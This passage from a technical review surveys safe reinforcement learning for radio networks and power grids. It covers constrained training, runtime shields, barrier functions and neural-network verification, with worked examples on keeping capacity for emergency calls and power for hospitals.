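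The ranking also applies only to expected results, so the failures could still all happen on one night. Algorithms that train a policy directly use Lagrangian weights to protect the first aim, which brings back the problems of tuning and convergence.

Later work has mostly made the approach more practical. Rietz and colleagues (2024) adapted it to continuous actions, such as a robot's movements, by restricting lower-priority tasks to actions that are nearly optimal for the higher-priority ones. Tercan and Prabhu (2024) showed that an older algorithm, which applies thresholds to the estimates in each state, can fail to find the right policy, and proposed adjusting the policy as a whole instead.

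### Experiments on networks and grids

*SafeSlice* (Nagib, Abou-Zeid and Hassanein, 2025) tested what happens to learning agents when conditions change. The researchers simulated a mast that divides its capacity among three slices, for video, phone calls and virtual-reality gaming. In training, the agents had to use little capacity while keeping the delay for gamers below 10 milliseconds. The researchers then tested them with familiar or unfamiliar traffic, and with the same limit or a stricter one of 5 milliseconds.

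The Lagrangian agent performed well only when both the traffic and the limit resembled those in training. An agent whose reward included a penalty for delay used the least capacity but did not keep the long-term average within the limit in any of the four kinds of test. The researchers' system did best. It committed up to 93% fewer violations than the other agents and used slightly less capacity than the Lagrangian agent. However, it relied partly on a separate component that replaced actions whose predicted delay was too long. That component was less reliable under the stricter limit, perhaps because its predictions had a typical error of 4.4 milliseconds, nearly as large as that limit.

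*SliceFed* (Mohammadi, Hashemi Natanzi and colleagues, 2026) tested slicing with a much tighter deadline, requiring packets in a low-latency slice to arrive within 1 millisecond. It simulated seven neighboring masts, each with a Lagrangian agent and a limit on its interference with the others. The agents missed some deadlines early in training but almost none later, including when the researchers varied the low-latency traffic. A rule that shared capacity in proportion to each slice's queue length missed the deadline for about 40% of packets.

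The simplest baseline, a fixed rule that gave each slice a third of the capacity, was also highly reliable and earned a slightly higher reward than the trained agents. Mohammadi and colleagues explain that this rule ignores interference and reserves capacity whether or not anyone needs it. These are real drawbacks, but the experiment doesn't show that training protects the deadline better than a plain reservation. The method is also less adaptive than it sounds, because its penalty weights can rise but never fall. This is because its formulas count each violation as zero or more and set the budget at zero.

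*LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to reroute power in a simulated grid by switching connections. During training, a language model suggested alternatives to poor decisions. On a grid with 36 substations, the agent trained this way had at least one overloaded line in 0.8% of time steps, compared with 2.5% for an agent without safety training. Voltages were out of range in 1.4% of steps instead of 7.1%, and the grid ran about twice as long before collapsing. Another agent, trained with corrections from a physics-based rule, had overloads in only 0.5% of steps, but its grid collapsed about as early as the one without safety training. Running the language model lengthened training from about 5 hours to 35.

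These results are weak evidence for trained constraints, because the safety penalty in the published method can never take effect. It applies only when the predicted safety cost exceeds 1, and the network that predicts this cost outputs only values between 0 and 1. The improvement must therefore have another cause, probably the language model's suggestions.

None of these experiments protects an emergency class. The slicing agents protect service targets for gaming and low-latency traffic, and the grid agents protect equipment and voltage limits without distinguishing a hospital from any other customer. *PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes somewhat closer with a set of simulated grid tasks for testing such agents. In one task, a data center that has lost its grid connection must keep its critical equipment running. But that task measures safety by power imbalance, overheating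 and unfinished computing jobs, and no task ranks hospitals above other customers.

Training that works for a service target may not work for emergency calls. In the standard setting of *SliceFed*, more than 60% of arriving packets belonged to the low-latency slice, and they arrived at a steady average rate, so the agents had a constant supply of protected traffic to learn from. Emergency calls are a tiny share of a network's traffic and may surge when a cell is full, so an agent would have far fewer chances to learn how to handle them.

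## What can a runtime shield promise?

How well a trained agent protects emergency calls depends on how well it was trained. Engineers can add a separate component, a **shield**, between the agent and the network. The shield checks each action the agent proposes and blocks or replaces unsafe ones, so emergency calls keep their priority even if the agent has learned nothing about them. It also works during training, so calls don't have to fail before the agent learns to protect them.

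A shield can guarantee that a particular failure never happens if the engineers' model of the network is correct. It is much harder to guarantee that the probability of failure stays below a small limit.

### Working backwards from a refused call

Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) explain how to build a classical shield in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Engineers write a model that lists the system's states, the actions available in each state and everything that could happen next. They mark the bad states, and a program works backwards to find every state from which the agent can't be sure of avoiding them. The remaining states form the **safe set**, from which the agent can be sure of avoiding the bad states indefinitely if it chooses the right actions. The shield allows only actions that are certain to keep the system in this set.

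The program ignores probabilities. It treats the outside world as an opponent who always chooses the worst event that the model allows.

In a simple example, a cell has four channels. Each minute the agent admits or refuses one ordinary call, and then at most one emergency call arrives. Ordinary calls can last indefinitely, and the network can't cut them off. No more than two emergency calls are ever in progress at once. The bad state is one in which an emergency call arrives and no channel is free.

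The program starts with a set $D_0$ that contains only the bad state, and enlarges it in rounds:

$$D_{k+1} = D_k \cup \{\, s : \text{whatever the agent does in } s, \text{ some event leads into } D_k \,\}$$

The first round adds the two full states in which another emergency call could still arrive: four ordinary calls, and three ordinary calls with one emergency call. The second round adds the state with three ordinary calls and no emergency call, because an emergency call would take the last channel and bring the cell into a state from the first round. The third round adds nothing, so the program stops.

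| Emergency calls in progress | 0 ordinary calls | 1 ordinary | 2 ordinary | 3 ordinary | 4 ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | safe | safe | safe | dangerous (round 2) | dangerous (round 1) |
| 1 | safe | safe | safe | dangerous (round 1) | impossible |
| 2 | safe | safe | safe | impossible | impossible |

In every safe state the cell has at most two ordinary calls, so the shield refuses a third. The program has in effect computed a reservation that wastes less capacity than the fixed reserve in the earlier telephone example. With one ordinary and one emergency call in progress, the shield admits another ordinary call because only one more emergency call can arrive, whereas a fixed reserve of two channels would refuse it.

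The guarantee holds only while the model matches reality. The cell could be full when a third simultaneous emergency call arrives, or when the second arrives if a channel has broken down. The shield also can't protect an emergency call that the phone has not flagged as one. Whether engineers can prove that the model and the shield's code are correct is a separate problem.

Size is another difficulty. The program's running time grows only in proportion to the number of states, but that number grows exponentially with the number of cells. The small cell has 12 states, so ten such cells modeled together have $12^{10}$, about 62 billion. Könighofer and colleagues report shields for models with billions of states. Engineers make this possible partly by leaving out everything irrelevant to safety. The software in Pranger and Könighofer (2026), *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*,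 lists every state separately, so it handles only small models. Pranger and Könighofer consider building an accurate model the main remaining obstacle for users.

### Offering a menu or correcting a choice

A shield can connect to an agent in two ways. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. When the small cell has two ordinary calls, the list contains only "refuse". A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces an unsafe choice with a **fallback action**.

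A pre-shield leaves the final choice to the agent, but it works only with learning algorithms that accept a list of forbidden actions. A post-shield works with any agent, including one from a supplier whose code the operator can't change, but it can interfere with training. If the shield replaces the agent's "admit" with "refuse" and the training program still credits the result to "admit", the agent learns something false about the effect of admitting. Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the result to the action the shield carried out.

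The engineer also has to choose the fallback action. According to Pranger and Könighofer, it can be a fixed action such as doing nothing, the available action with the lowest risk, or the safe action that the agent rates highest.

When actions are quantities, such as amounts of power, the shield can choose the safe action nearest to the agent's proposal. Engineers call this **projection**. Hou, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *DistFlow Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Voltage Magnitude Regulation in Distribution Networks*, use it to keep voltages within limits on a local grid. If the agent proposes the list of power levels $a$, the shield solves

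$$\min_{x}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - a \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad v_{\min}^2 + \epsilon \;\le\; v(x)^2 \;\le\; v_{\max}^2 - \epsilon$$

Here $v(x)$ is the predicted voltage at each point of the grid, and $\epsilon$ is a margin for errors in the prediction. The shield compares squared voltages because its simplified grid equations are linear in them.

The nearest safe action can cut power to a service that should have priority. Suppose the agent proposes 30 kilowatts for a car park and 20 for a clinic farther along the same line. Each kilowatt at the clinic lowers the voltage twice as much as one at the car park. The voltage stays within its limits if the car park's power plus twice the clinic's is at most 60, but the proposal comes to 70. The nearest safe action is 28 kilowatts for the car park and 16 for the clinic, so the clinic loses twice as much as the car park. If engineers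 want the clinic to come first, they have to add a constraint that it gets its full 20 kilowatts. The nearest safe action then cuts only the car park, to 20 kilowatts.

In tests on a simulated residential grid, Hou and colleagues' shield kept all voltages within 5% of the normal level on 30 days that the agent had not seen in training. The best agent without a shield broke the limits in about 14 of the 96 quarter-hours in a day. With a margin $\epsilon$ equivalent to about 0.1% of the normal voltage, the shield prevented all violations during training. Half that margin was not enough, because the errors in the shield's simplified equations were too large.

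The same test included a shield that had learned from data how actions affect voltages, instead of using grid equations. It failed to keep voltages within limits, and the agent using it did worse than the same kind of agent without a shield. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN*, the radio system that Nagib and colleagues tested has a similar weakness because its safe set also comes from a learned model.

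### How far ahead to look

A simpler kind of shield simulates the proposed action one step ahead and blocks it if the result is bad. This requires no backward calculation, but it can allow an action that makes a later failure unavoidable.

When the small cell is carrying two ordinary calls, admitting a third leaves one channel free. No emergency call can fail in that minute, so a one-step shield allows the third call. If an emergency call then takes the last channel and another arrives a minute later, the second emergency call fails, and by then the agent can't prevent it.

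A shield must look further ahead when the system takes longer to recover. If the network could move one ordinary call to a neighboring cell at the start of each minute, one free channel would always be enough, because the agent could free another before the next emergency call arrived. A one-step shield would then be adequate.

Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested a one-step shield on a small simulated transmission grid. The agent could disconnect a power line or do nothing, and the shield vetoed any action that it predicted would load a line above 98% of its limit. Over 30 runs of up to 200 steps, the grid survived for an average of 187.6 steps with the shield and 164.3 without it. The shield helped, but some shielded runs still ended early, since the average was below 200. Malik lists the one-step lookahead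 as a limitation, especially for overloads that take time to develop.

When Malik also disconnected a line by force, the shielded grid lasted 158 steps and the unshielded one about 50. However, the most heavily loaded line in the shielded runs reached 114% of its limit on average. Part of the reason may be that, according to the appendix, the shield replaced a vetoed action with doing nothing, which can't relieve a line that is already overloaded. The main text instead describes a search for a nearby safe action. The preprint still contains a drafting note about inserting charts, so its numbers need some caution.

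*Shielded Controller Units for RL with Operational Constraints Applied to Remote Microgrids* (Nekoei, Blondin-Massé and colleagues, 2026) describes a shield for the simulated power supply of a remote village with a wind turbine, a battery and two fuel generators. The researchers, from the utility Hydro-Québec, the research institute Mila and elsewhere, divided the shield into layers to keep each part simple. Each device has its own layer, and the battery's layer normally keeps the charge between 10% and 90%. The next layer coordinates the generators, and the top layer keeps supply equal to demand. Because a lower layer may change a command from above, the upper layers simulate the lower ones before committing to an action.

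A generator takes five minutes to cool down and three to warm up, so one that the agent switches off can be unavailable for eight minutes. The shield's top layer therefore simulates the next nine minutes, assuming that the battery discharges at full power while demand rises toward its historical maximum and the wind drops toward its minimum, each at the fastest rate on record. If supply falls short at any point in the simulation, the shield changes the command to the generators.

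The system met every constraint in tests on 100 simulated days, which used real demand and wind data. The shielded agent used 24% less fuel than a control rule now used in industry, with similar battery wear. An agent trained with a Lagrangian method also avoided shortages but used more fuel. An agent with only a penalty for shortages, and no lookahead shield, still caused some shortages.

The guarantee depends on accurate simulations of the equipment, known as digital twins, and on demand never rising faster than it has in the past. In the tests, the twins received the exact state of every device, so the results don't show how much error the shield could tolerate. The shield protects the village's supply as a whole and would need another rule to put a clinic ahead of other buildings.

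### Allowing a small risk

Sometimes no action is completely safe. Any radio mast can fail, so if the model includes mast failures, a classical shield may find that its safe set is empty. Engineers then usually allow a small probability of harm. For each action $a$ in state $s$, the shield calculates

$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; m(s')$$

$P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the action leads to state $s'$, and $m(s')$ is the lowest probability of harm that the agent can achieve from there. The shield allows the action if its risk is within the limit.

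This rule doesn't enforce the limit. In an example from Könighofer and colleagues, an agent makes four decisions in a row. Each time it can choose a safe action or one with a 10% chance of harm, and the limit for the whole sequence is 10%. The shield allows the risky action at every step, because if the agent acted safely afterwards, the chance of harm from that step onward would be only 10%. An agent that takes the risky action every time causes harm with a probability of $1 - 0.9^4$, or about 34%.

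Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge and accept this problem because the stricter alternatives tend to be overcautious and hard to compute. Another common type, the $\delta$-shield, blocks actions that are too risky compared with the safest one available. It also judges each step separately, so the risks can add up in the same way.

An ideal shield would keep every agent within the risk limit and never interfere with a policy that already respects it. If the limit is zero, a classical shield does both. But Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, proved that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are systems in which no shield can do both, even if it keeps a running total of the risk taken so far.

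Their proof uses a very small example. Suppose each evening is either stormy or calm, with equal probability. In both cases the agent can take a safe action or a risky one that is certain to cause harm. The limit on the probability of harm is 0.5. The four possible policies give these results:

| Policy | Probability of harm | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action on every evening | 0 | Yes |
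| Risky action only on stormy evenings | 0.5 | Yes |
| Risky action only on calm evenings | 0.5 | Yes |
| Risky action on every evening | 1 | No |

Suppose the evening is stormy and the agent proposes the risky action. The shield has no information about what the agent would have done on a calm evening. If it blocks the action, it interferes with the second policy, which is within the limit. If it allows the action, it has to block the risky action on calm evenings to rule out the fourth policy, which interferes with the third. More computing power would not help, because the missing information is about an evening that didn't happen.

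The result applies to a limit of 0.1% as well as to 0.5, which would be absurdly high for emergency calls. An engineer has to give up one of the two properties. For a priority guarantee it should be the second, because blocking an acceptable policy reduces efficiency somewhat, while exceeding the limit breaks the guarantee.

Heck and colleagues describe several shields that make this trade-off in different ways. Their optimistic shield adds up the risk the agent has taken and counts only the minimum possible risk for all other circumstances. It never interferes with an acceptable policy, but in the example it allows the risky action on both kinds of evening. The pessimistic shield counts the maximum possible risk for other circumstances. It always enforces the limit, but it blocks both risky actions, and in their tests it was about as restrictive as a classical shield.

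The most useful new designs specify in advance the situations in which an agent may take the permitted risk. In the example, such a shield could allow the risky action on stormy evenings but never on calm ones. Heck and colleagues call a shield saturated if it enforces the limit and loosening it any further would break the limit. They build nearly saturated shields by going through a log of an agent's past choices. They add each choice to the permitted list only if even the worst agent that followed the list would stay within the limit.

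The order of entries in the log matters because early ones can use up the allowance. An operator who wants to avoid failures on stormy nights could leave out of the log any risky choices made on those nights, and the shield would then always block such choices.

The shield can also extend its list while in use, but only between runs. If it could change the list during an evening, it might permit the risky action on a stormy evening because nothing had used the allowance yet. It would do the same on a calm evening, and so allow harm every evening.

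Heck and colleagues compared the shields in simulations of a battery-powered device that serves requests and of drones that deliver packages. This table covers agents trained without regard to safety. It gives the share of their actions that each shield allowed and, for the two shields that permit some risk, the resulting probability of harm:

| Task and limit on harm | Classical shield | Common probabilistic shield | New shield built from a log |
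|---|---|---|---|
| Battery, 1% | 77% allowed | 100% allowed, 47.9% harm | 79% allowed, 1.0% harm |
| Battery, 20% | 77% allowed | 100% allowed, 47.9% harm | 91% allowed, 9.7% harm |
| Drone, 1% | 21% allowed | 21% allowed, 0.1% harm | 22% allowed, 1.0% harm |
| Drone, 20% | 21% allowed | 100% allowed, 24.0% harm | 66% allowed, 20.0% harm |
| Drone on a larger map, 20% | 16% allowed | 92% allowed, 13.9% harm | 74% allowed, 20.0% harm |

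In the battery task, the common shield blocked nothing, even with a limit of 1%, and the probability of harm was almost 48%. On the larger drone map, it stayed within the limit and allowed more actions than the new shield, but its method didn't guarantee that it would stay within the limit.

The new shield kept to every limit, but its advantage over the classical shield was much smaller at a limit of 1% than at 20%. Limits for emergency calls would be far below 1%, so an operator might gain little by replacing a classical shield with the new kind. The new kind also requires exact knowledge of the probabilities in the model, and the chance that a mast fails during a storm is hard to estimate.

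### A shield for radio networks

*xTRUCE* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest existing system to a shield for a phone network. It is designed for networks in which several apps from different suppliers, some driven by language models, try to control the same masts. One app may be built to save energy and another to speed up data. The apps can only submit targets, and xTRUCE calculates the action that the network carries out.

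xTRUCE sorts requirements into three layers. Physical limits come first and the operator's rules second, and both are hard constraints. The operator's rules include a minimum data rate for a protected group of users. The apps' targets come last, and xTRUCE may miss them. When it can't meet them all, it relaxes them in lexicographic order, starting with the least important.

Xia and colleagues simulated four cells with 20 users, three of whom had a guaranteed rate of 2 megabits per second, and corrupted the apps' requests to varying degrees. With xTRUCE, no protected user fell below the guaranteed rate. When the network carried out the requests directly, at least one fell below it in 30% to 86% of decisions. When the network first adjusted the requests to respect the physical limits, this happened in 65% to 92% of decisions, so enforcing those limits without a priority rule did not protect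 these users.

A test with real radio equipment used one indoor cell and four devices, one of which was guaranteed a rate of 0.5 megabits per second. The system had a tenth of a second to make each decision. Its calculation missed that deadline in 58 of 540 decisions and produced no verified result in another 33. In all 91 cases, the system used a fallback action that it had verified against the hard constraints, either the previous action, if it was still safe, or a simple cautious one. The protected device never fell below its guaranteed rate.

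The guarantee depends on a safe cautious action existing at every moment. The rules limit how much the network can change from one decision to the next, so an action that is safe now could leave the network unable to adapt when a protected user's signal weakens. A classical shield's backward calculation would check for this, but xTRUCE relies on the assumption that it won't happen. Xia and colleagues simulated only cases where the guaranteed rates were physically achievable.

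The protected users were also a fixed group. An emergency caller appears without warning, so the network would first have to admit the call and add the caller to the group. The small cell's shield handles that first step, which suggests a real network would need both kinds of protection.

*Criticality-Based Guard Rail Validation for AI Agent Decisions in Autonomous Telecom Networks*, by Sharma (2026) of the equipment maker Ericsson, proposes a less demanding check. Its motivating example is an energy-saving app that switches off a cell with no traffic, although that cell is the only one providing emergency coverage in the area. The scheme scores each proposed action on factors such as the type of action and the service it affects, and applies stricter checks to actions with higher scores.

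An autonomous agent that switches off a single cell with an emergency slice would score 12 out of 21 if it could reverse the action immediately. At that score, a second, independent system would have to assess the action, and it could apply a rule such as never switching off the last cell that serves an emergency slice.

The scheme could miss less obvious dangers. In a network without slices, it treats every cell as ordinary mobile broadband. Reducing the power of the only cell in an area would therefore score 7, which triggers only a check against preset ranges. If the operator has not set a range, the action goes ahead, even if callers at the edge of the cell lose coverage. The last-cell rule is also based only on current coverage. If two cells cover an area, the agent can switch one off, and a fault in the other would then leave the area without coverage until the first restarts. Sharma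 presents the scheme as a practical way to reduce risk and explicitly offers no formal guarantee.

### The price of caution

Critics often object that shields, because they are designed for the worst case, block many harmless actions. Suppose the four-channel cell receives 2 erlangs of ordinary traffic and very few emergency calls. It refuses 9.5% of ordinary calls without a shield and 40% with the shield, which limits ordinary calls to two channels.

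The shield could keep the same promise and refuse fewer ordinary calls if the network had a faster way to make room. If the network could move one ordinary call to a neighboring cell each minute, the shield would have to keep only one channel free, and the cell would refuse 21% of ordinary calls. With preemption, the shield could let ordinary calls fill the cell, and the share refused would fall back to 9.5%.

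In the experiments, the shields' effect on performance varied widely. Könighofer and colleagues trained a simulated drone to deliver packages in wind. A shield that allowed no risk forced the drone to take the longest route, which reduced its final reward. With shields that allowed a 3% or 5% risk over the next 20 steps, the drone learned faster and collected more reward than without a shield.

On a larger grid, Malik found that a shield brought no visible benefit. The agent survived all 200 steps with or without it, although the shield blocked 18.8 actions per run. The average peak load on the lines was slightly higher with the shield, at 91% of the limit compared with 88% without it.

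Other shielded agents performed better than their unshielded rivals. In the voltage experiment, the shielded agent's cost differed by 11.6% from that of an ideal plan with perfect forecasts, compared with 35.9% for the best unshielded agent. Hou and colleagues attribute the improvement to better training data, because the shield corrected unsafe actions before the agent learned from them. The village microgrid also used less fuel with its worst-case lookahead than without it. Agents that had to learn from penalties for shortages became overcautious and ran the generators longer.

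A shield doesn't make a poor agent useful. When Nekoei and colleagues put an agent that acted at random behind their shield, the constraints held but the agent performed badly. They also tried penalizing an agent during training whenever the shield intervened. That agent became more cautious and performed worse than one that received no penalty.

The number of interventions also depends on the agent. In Malik's tests with a disconnected line, the shield vetoed about one in seven of a basic agent's actions, or 23.6 per run. With an agent that chose among broader strategies, it vetoed one action every four runs, and the grid survived all 200 steps in every run.

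## What can be proved about a controller before it runs?

A shield works while the system runs. Engineers can also analyze the controller beforehand and try to prove that it will never bring the system into a bad state. Such a proof covers a **safety envelope**, the range of states and actions within which engineers have shown the controller to be safe. All these proofs have the same form:

$$x_0 \in S, \quad x_{t+1} = f(x_t, \pi(x_t), w_t), \quad w_t \in W \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; x_t \notin B \;\text{ for every } t$$

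Here $x_t$ is the state at step $t$, $\pi$ is the controller's policy, $f$ is the engineers' model of the system, and $w_t$ is a disturbance, such as a change in demand. If the system starts in the set $S$, behaves as modeled, and meets only disturbances in the set $W$, it never reaches the bad states $B$. The proof doesn't apply if any of those three conditions fails.

### A boundary that no step can cross

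Suppose a controller has to keep 20% of a cell's capacity free for emergency calls. Every second, it moves the share $x$ that ordinary traffic uses halfway toward a target of 60%. Changes in demand then push the share up or down by at most 10 percentage points:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + 0.5\,(0.6 - x_t) + w_t = 0.5\,x_t + 0.3 + w_t, \qquad |w_t| \le 0.1$$

If the share is at most 0.8 now, it will be at most $0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.8$ a second later. The same argument applies to every later second, so ordinary traffic that starts at or below 80% stays there. Engineers call a set of states that the system can't leave **forward-invariant**. The function $h(x) = 0.8 - x$ is a **barrier function** for this set. It is negative outside the set and zero or positive inside, and no permitted step takes it below zero.

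This proof has no margin for error. If demand could add 12 percentage points in a second, a share of 80% could rise to 82%, and the emergency capacity would no longer be safe.

The shield for the four-channel cell relied on a set like this too, but a program had to find it by listing every state. A barrier function needs no list, so it suits quantities such as voltage, which can take infinitely many values. For systems that change continuously, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give the condition

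$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha\,h$$

for some positive number $\alpha$. Far from the boundary, where $h$ is large, the system may approach it quickly. At the boundary $h$ is zero, so the system may only move along it or back inside.

Checking a barrier function is usually easier than finding one. In the cell, the limit itself works as the barrier. A system with momentum, such as a grid whose frequency is falling, can be within its limits but already certain to break them, so the barrier has to exclude such states too.

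### Bounding every future state

Reachability analysis doesn't require anyone to find a barrier. A program starts with a whole set of possible states and calculates a set that contains everything they could become one step later, and then repeats this. If ordinary traffic in the cell starts anywhere between 50% and 70%, the bounds develop like this:

| Seconds from now | Lowest possible share | Highest possible share |
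|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 70% |
| 1 | 45% | 75% |
| 2 | 42.5% | 77.5% |
| 3 | 41.25% | 78.75% |

No set in the table contains any of the bad states above 80%, which proves that the cell is safe for three seconds. Calculating ten more rows would extend the proof by ten seconds. Proving that the cell is permanently safe requires an argument about all later rows, which the barrier function provides.

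The bounds in this table are exact because the model is a simple formula. According to Li and colleagues, calculating the reachable states exactly is generally intractable when the system is nonlinear or the controller is a neural network. Programs therefore calculate a set that is certain to contain every reachable state but may contain others too. The excess can grow at each step until the set includes bad states that the real system would never reach. The program then can't prove that the controller is safe, even if it is.

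### Checking a neural network over a range of inputs

Testing a neural network on a million inputs can reveal a mistake, but can't rule one out for the inputs in between. Verification programs instead calculate bounds on the output for every input in a range. A very small network shows how they do this:

$$y = \max(0,\,x) - \max(0,\,x-1), \qquad 0 \le x \le 2$$

Here $x$ is the demand from ordinary traffic as a multiple of the cell's capacity, and $y$ is the share of capacity that the network allocates to it. Each $\max(0,\cdot)$ is a **ReLU**, the most common building block of such networks. The engineers want to prove that $y$ is at most 1, because the cell can't allocate more capacity than it has.

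Interval bound propagation, the method that requires the least computation, calculates a separate range for each term. The first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the difference lies between $0-1=-1$ and $2-0=2$. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the rule, because the method treats the two terms as independent even though the first can be 2 only when the second is 1.

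Splitting the problem into cases gives the exact answer. When $x$ is at most 1, the second term is zero and $y = x$. When $x$ is more than 1, $y = x - (x-1) = 1$. The true range is therefore 0 to 1, and the rule holds. The exact answer depends on cancelling $x$ in the second case. A program that split the inputs but still used plain intervals would need 100 pieces between 1 and 2 to prove even that $y$ is at most 1.01, and no number of pieces would prove that $y$ is at most 1.

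A third method replaces each bend with straight lines above and below it. The second term is never less than $x-1$, so $y$ is never more than $x-(x-1) = 1$, which proves the rule without any splitting. The proof depends on which line is used. The second term is also never less than 0, but using that line proves only that $y$ is at most $x$, which can be 2.

The verifier $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN, which Li and colleagues describe, combines these ideas. It first searches for a counterexample. If engineers used it to try to prove that $y$ never exceeds 0.8, so that a fifth of the cell stayed free, it could return the counterexample $x = 0.9$. If it finds none, it bounds the network with straight lines. Where the bounds are too loose, it splits the inputs into smaller ranges and tries again, handling tens of thousands of ranges at once on a graphics processor.

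Exact answers take a lot of computation because of splitting. Each ReLU can double the number of cases, so a network with 750 of them, which is still small, could have more than $10^{225}$ cases. Verifiers can rule out most cases without examining them, but they often run out of time and return "unknown", as *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026) explains in its account of the same verifier. An operator who needs a guarantee has to treat an unknown result as a failure, even though the controller may be safe.

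The same verifier can check a barrier function for a controller that contains a neural network. The verifier accepts only box-shaped ranges, with a lower and an upper limit for each variable, but safe sets often have curved edges. Li and colleagues therefore draw a box around the safe set, and the verifier has to prove that every state in the box either lies outside the safe set or meets the barrier condition.

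### Neural networks that imitate dispatch programs

Power engineers have applied these methods mainly to neural networks that approximate **optimal power flow**, a dispatch problem that includes the grid's physical limits. A trained neural network can give an answer thousands of times faster than a conventional program, but the answer may overload a line.

In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) were the first to calculate guaranteed worst cases for such networks. They used a simplified, linear model of the grid and described each ReLU with a variable that is either 0 or 1. An optimization program could then search the entire permitted range of demand for the input that caused the largest violation. They tested grids of up to 300 buses, the points where lines, power stations and customers connect. The true worst case was up to ten times as bad as the worst one in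 the test data.

The worst cases lay at the edges of the range of demand in the training data. Venzke and colleagues could reduce them by training a neural network on a wider range than it would have to handle. Their guarantees assume that the grid's layout never changes and that demand stays within the chosen range.

Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2021), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow*, later tried to lower the worst case by including the grid's equations in the training. *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (2023) reformulated the checks so that fast general-purpose verifiers could run them.

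The largest grid for which researchers have verified such a network has 793 buses. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) uses the full nonlinear equations for alternating current. During training, the researchers penalized the network for its calculated worst-case violation as well as for mistakes on individual examples. After training, they used $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN to test whether the violation could ever exceed a given size, and narrowed down that size by repeatedly halving the range.

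The table compares the worst voltage violation in 5,000 test cases with the limit that the verifier could prove. The figures are multiples of the normal voltage, so 0.05 means a voltage was outside its permitted range by 5% of normal.

| Grid | Ordinary training: worst in tests | Ordinary training: proved limit | Worst-case training: worst in tests | Worst-case training: proved limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
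| 57 buses | 0.00 | 3.44 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| 118 buses | 0.03 | 1.32 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| 300 buses | 0.13 | 2.73 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| 793 buses | 0.01 | 53.0 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

The improvement is large, but a possible violation of 35% is still far too much for a real grid, and Giraud and colleagues acknowledge that it may have to come down before widespread use. The true worst case on the largest grid is between 5% and 35%. Much of that gap probably comes from loose bounds. When the researchers shrank the range of demand almost to a single point, the calculation still allowed large violations, even though a network with only one possible input has only one possible output. The verifier also had at most 300 seconds for each search, so more computing time might narrow the gap.

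On the 57-bus grid, the verifier proved that the neural network would never overload a line. A second kind of neural network, which predicts only the settings of the power stations, never broke the voltage limits at the stations on the 118-bus grid. But it relies on a conventional program to calculate the rest of the grid's state, and the verifier can't analyze that program, so it can't check the lines.

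All these results assume that every customer's demand is between 60% and 100% of its nominal level. They also don't cover whether each customer gets the power it needs. On the 793-bus grid, worst-case training reduced the average match between supply and demand at individual loads from 89.5% to 84.9%, even though total supply matched total demand to within about 1.3%. To protect an individual load such as a hospital, engineers would have to add its supply to the properties that the verifier checks.

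*Fast and Certified Bounding of Security-Constrained DCOPF via Interval Bound Propagation* (Tekeler, Chevalier and colleagues, 2025) handles much larger grids, but it bounds the best result that any dispatch could achieve in a simplified electricity market and does not verify a controller. Computing the interval bounds took about 24 seconds per time period on a grid with 8,316 buses and 6,289 possible line failures. On grids small enough for an exact comparison, up to 617 buses, the bounds were off by less than 4% on average and by 22.56% at worst. Their accuracy on larger grids is unknown because the exact solver ran out of memory.

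*Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching* (Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the question of who loses power. It examines neural networks that select which power lines to switch off when wildfire is a risk. An optimization program searches for the combination of demand and fire risk at which switching off the lines the neural network selects would cut off the most customers, even after operators have adjusted the power stations as well as they can.

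On a 24-bus grid, this search found cases with 2.6 to 3.6 times as much load shedding as the worst of 100 random samples. On a 118-bus grid, it found cases with 22% to 44% more. These results prove that the worst case is at least this bad. A safety guarantee requires proof that the worst case is no worse than some limit, which Chevalier and colleagues leave to future work. Their measure also counts only the total power cut off, not which customers lose it.

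Some researchers use sampling instead when a system is too big to verify. *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) proves properties of small grids, tests medium-sized ones with samples, and argues that together these make a guarantee for the medium-sized grids "almost assured". These results may be good evidence for the guarantee, but they don't prove it.

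### Watching the assumptions

Every proof depends on assumptions, so it helps to check them while the controller runs. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes how Fulton and Platzer did this for learning agents in 2018 by deriving two monitors from a proof of safety. A controller monitor checks that the proof allows the agent's next action, much as a shield does. A model monitor checks whether what the system actually did is possible under the model.

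In the cell with a 60% target, the model monitor needs only one line of arithmetic. If ordinary traffic uses 60% of capacity now, the model allows it to use between 50% and 70% a second later. If it uses 74% instead, the change exceeds the model's 10-point limit and the proof no longer applies. The emergency capacity is still free then, so the alarm comes in time for the operator to switch to a more cautious controller.

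The alarm can also come too late. If traffic is at 78% when demand adds 14 points, the share rises to 83%, and the monitor detects the broken assumption in the same second that the cell exceeds its limit. Engineers can guard against this by leaving a margin, for example by lowering the target from 60% to 55%. The same controller then keeps ordinary traffic at or below 75% as long as the original assumption holds, and a single surge of 15 points would take it to 80% at most. Like a larger reserve, this margin leaves less capacity for ordinary traffic every day.

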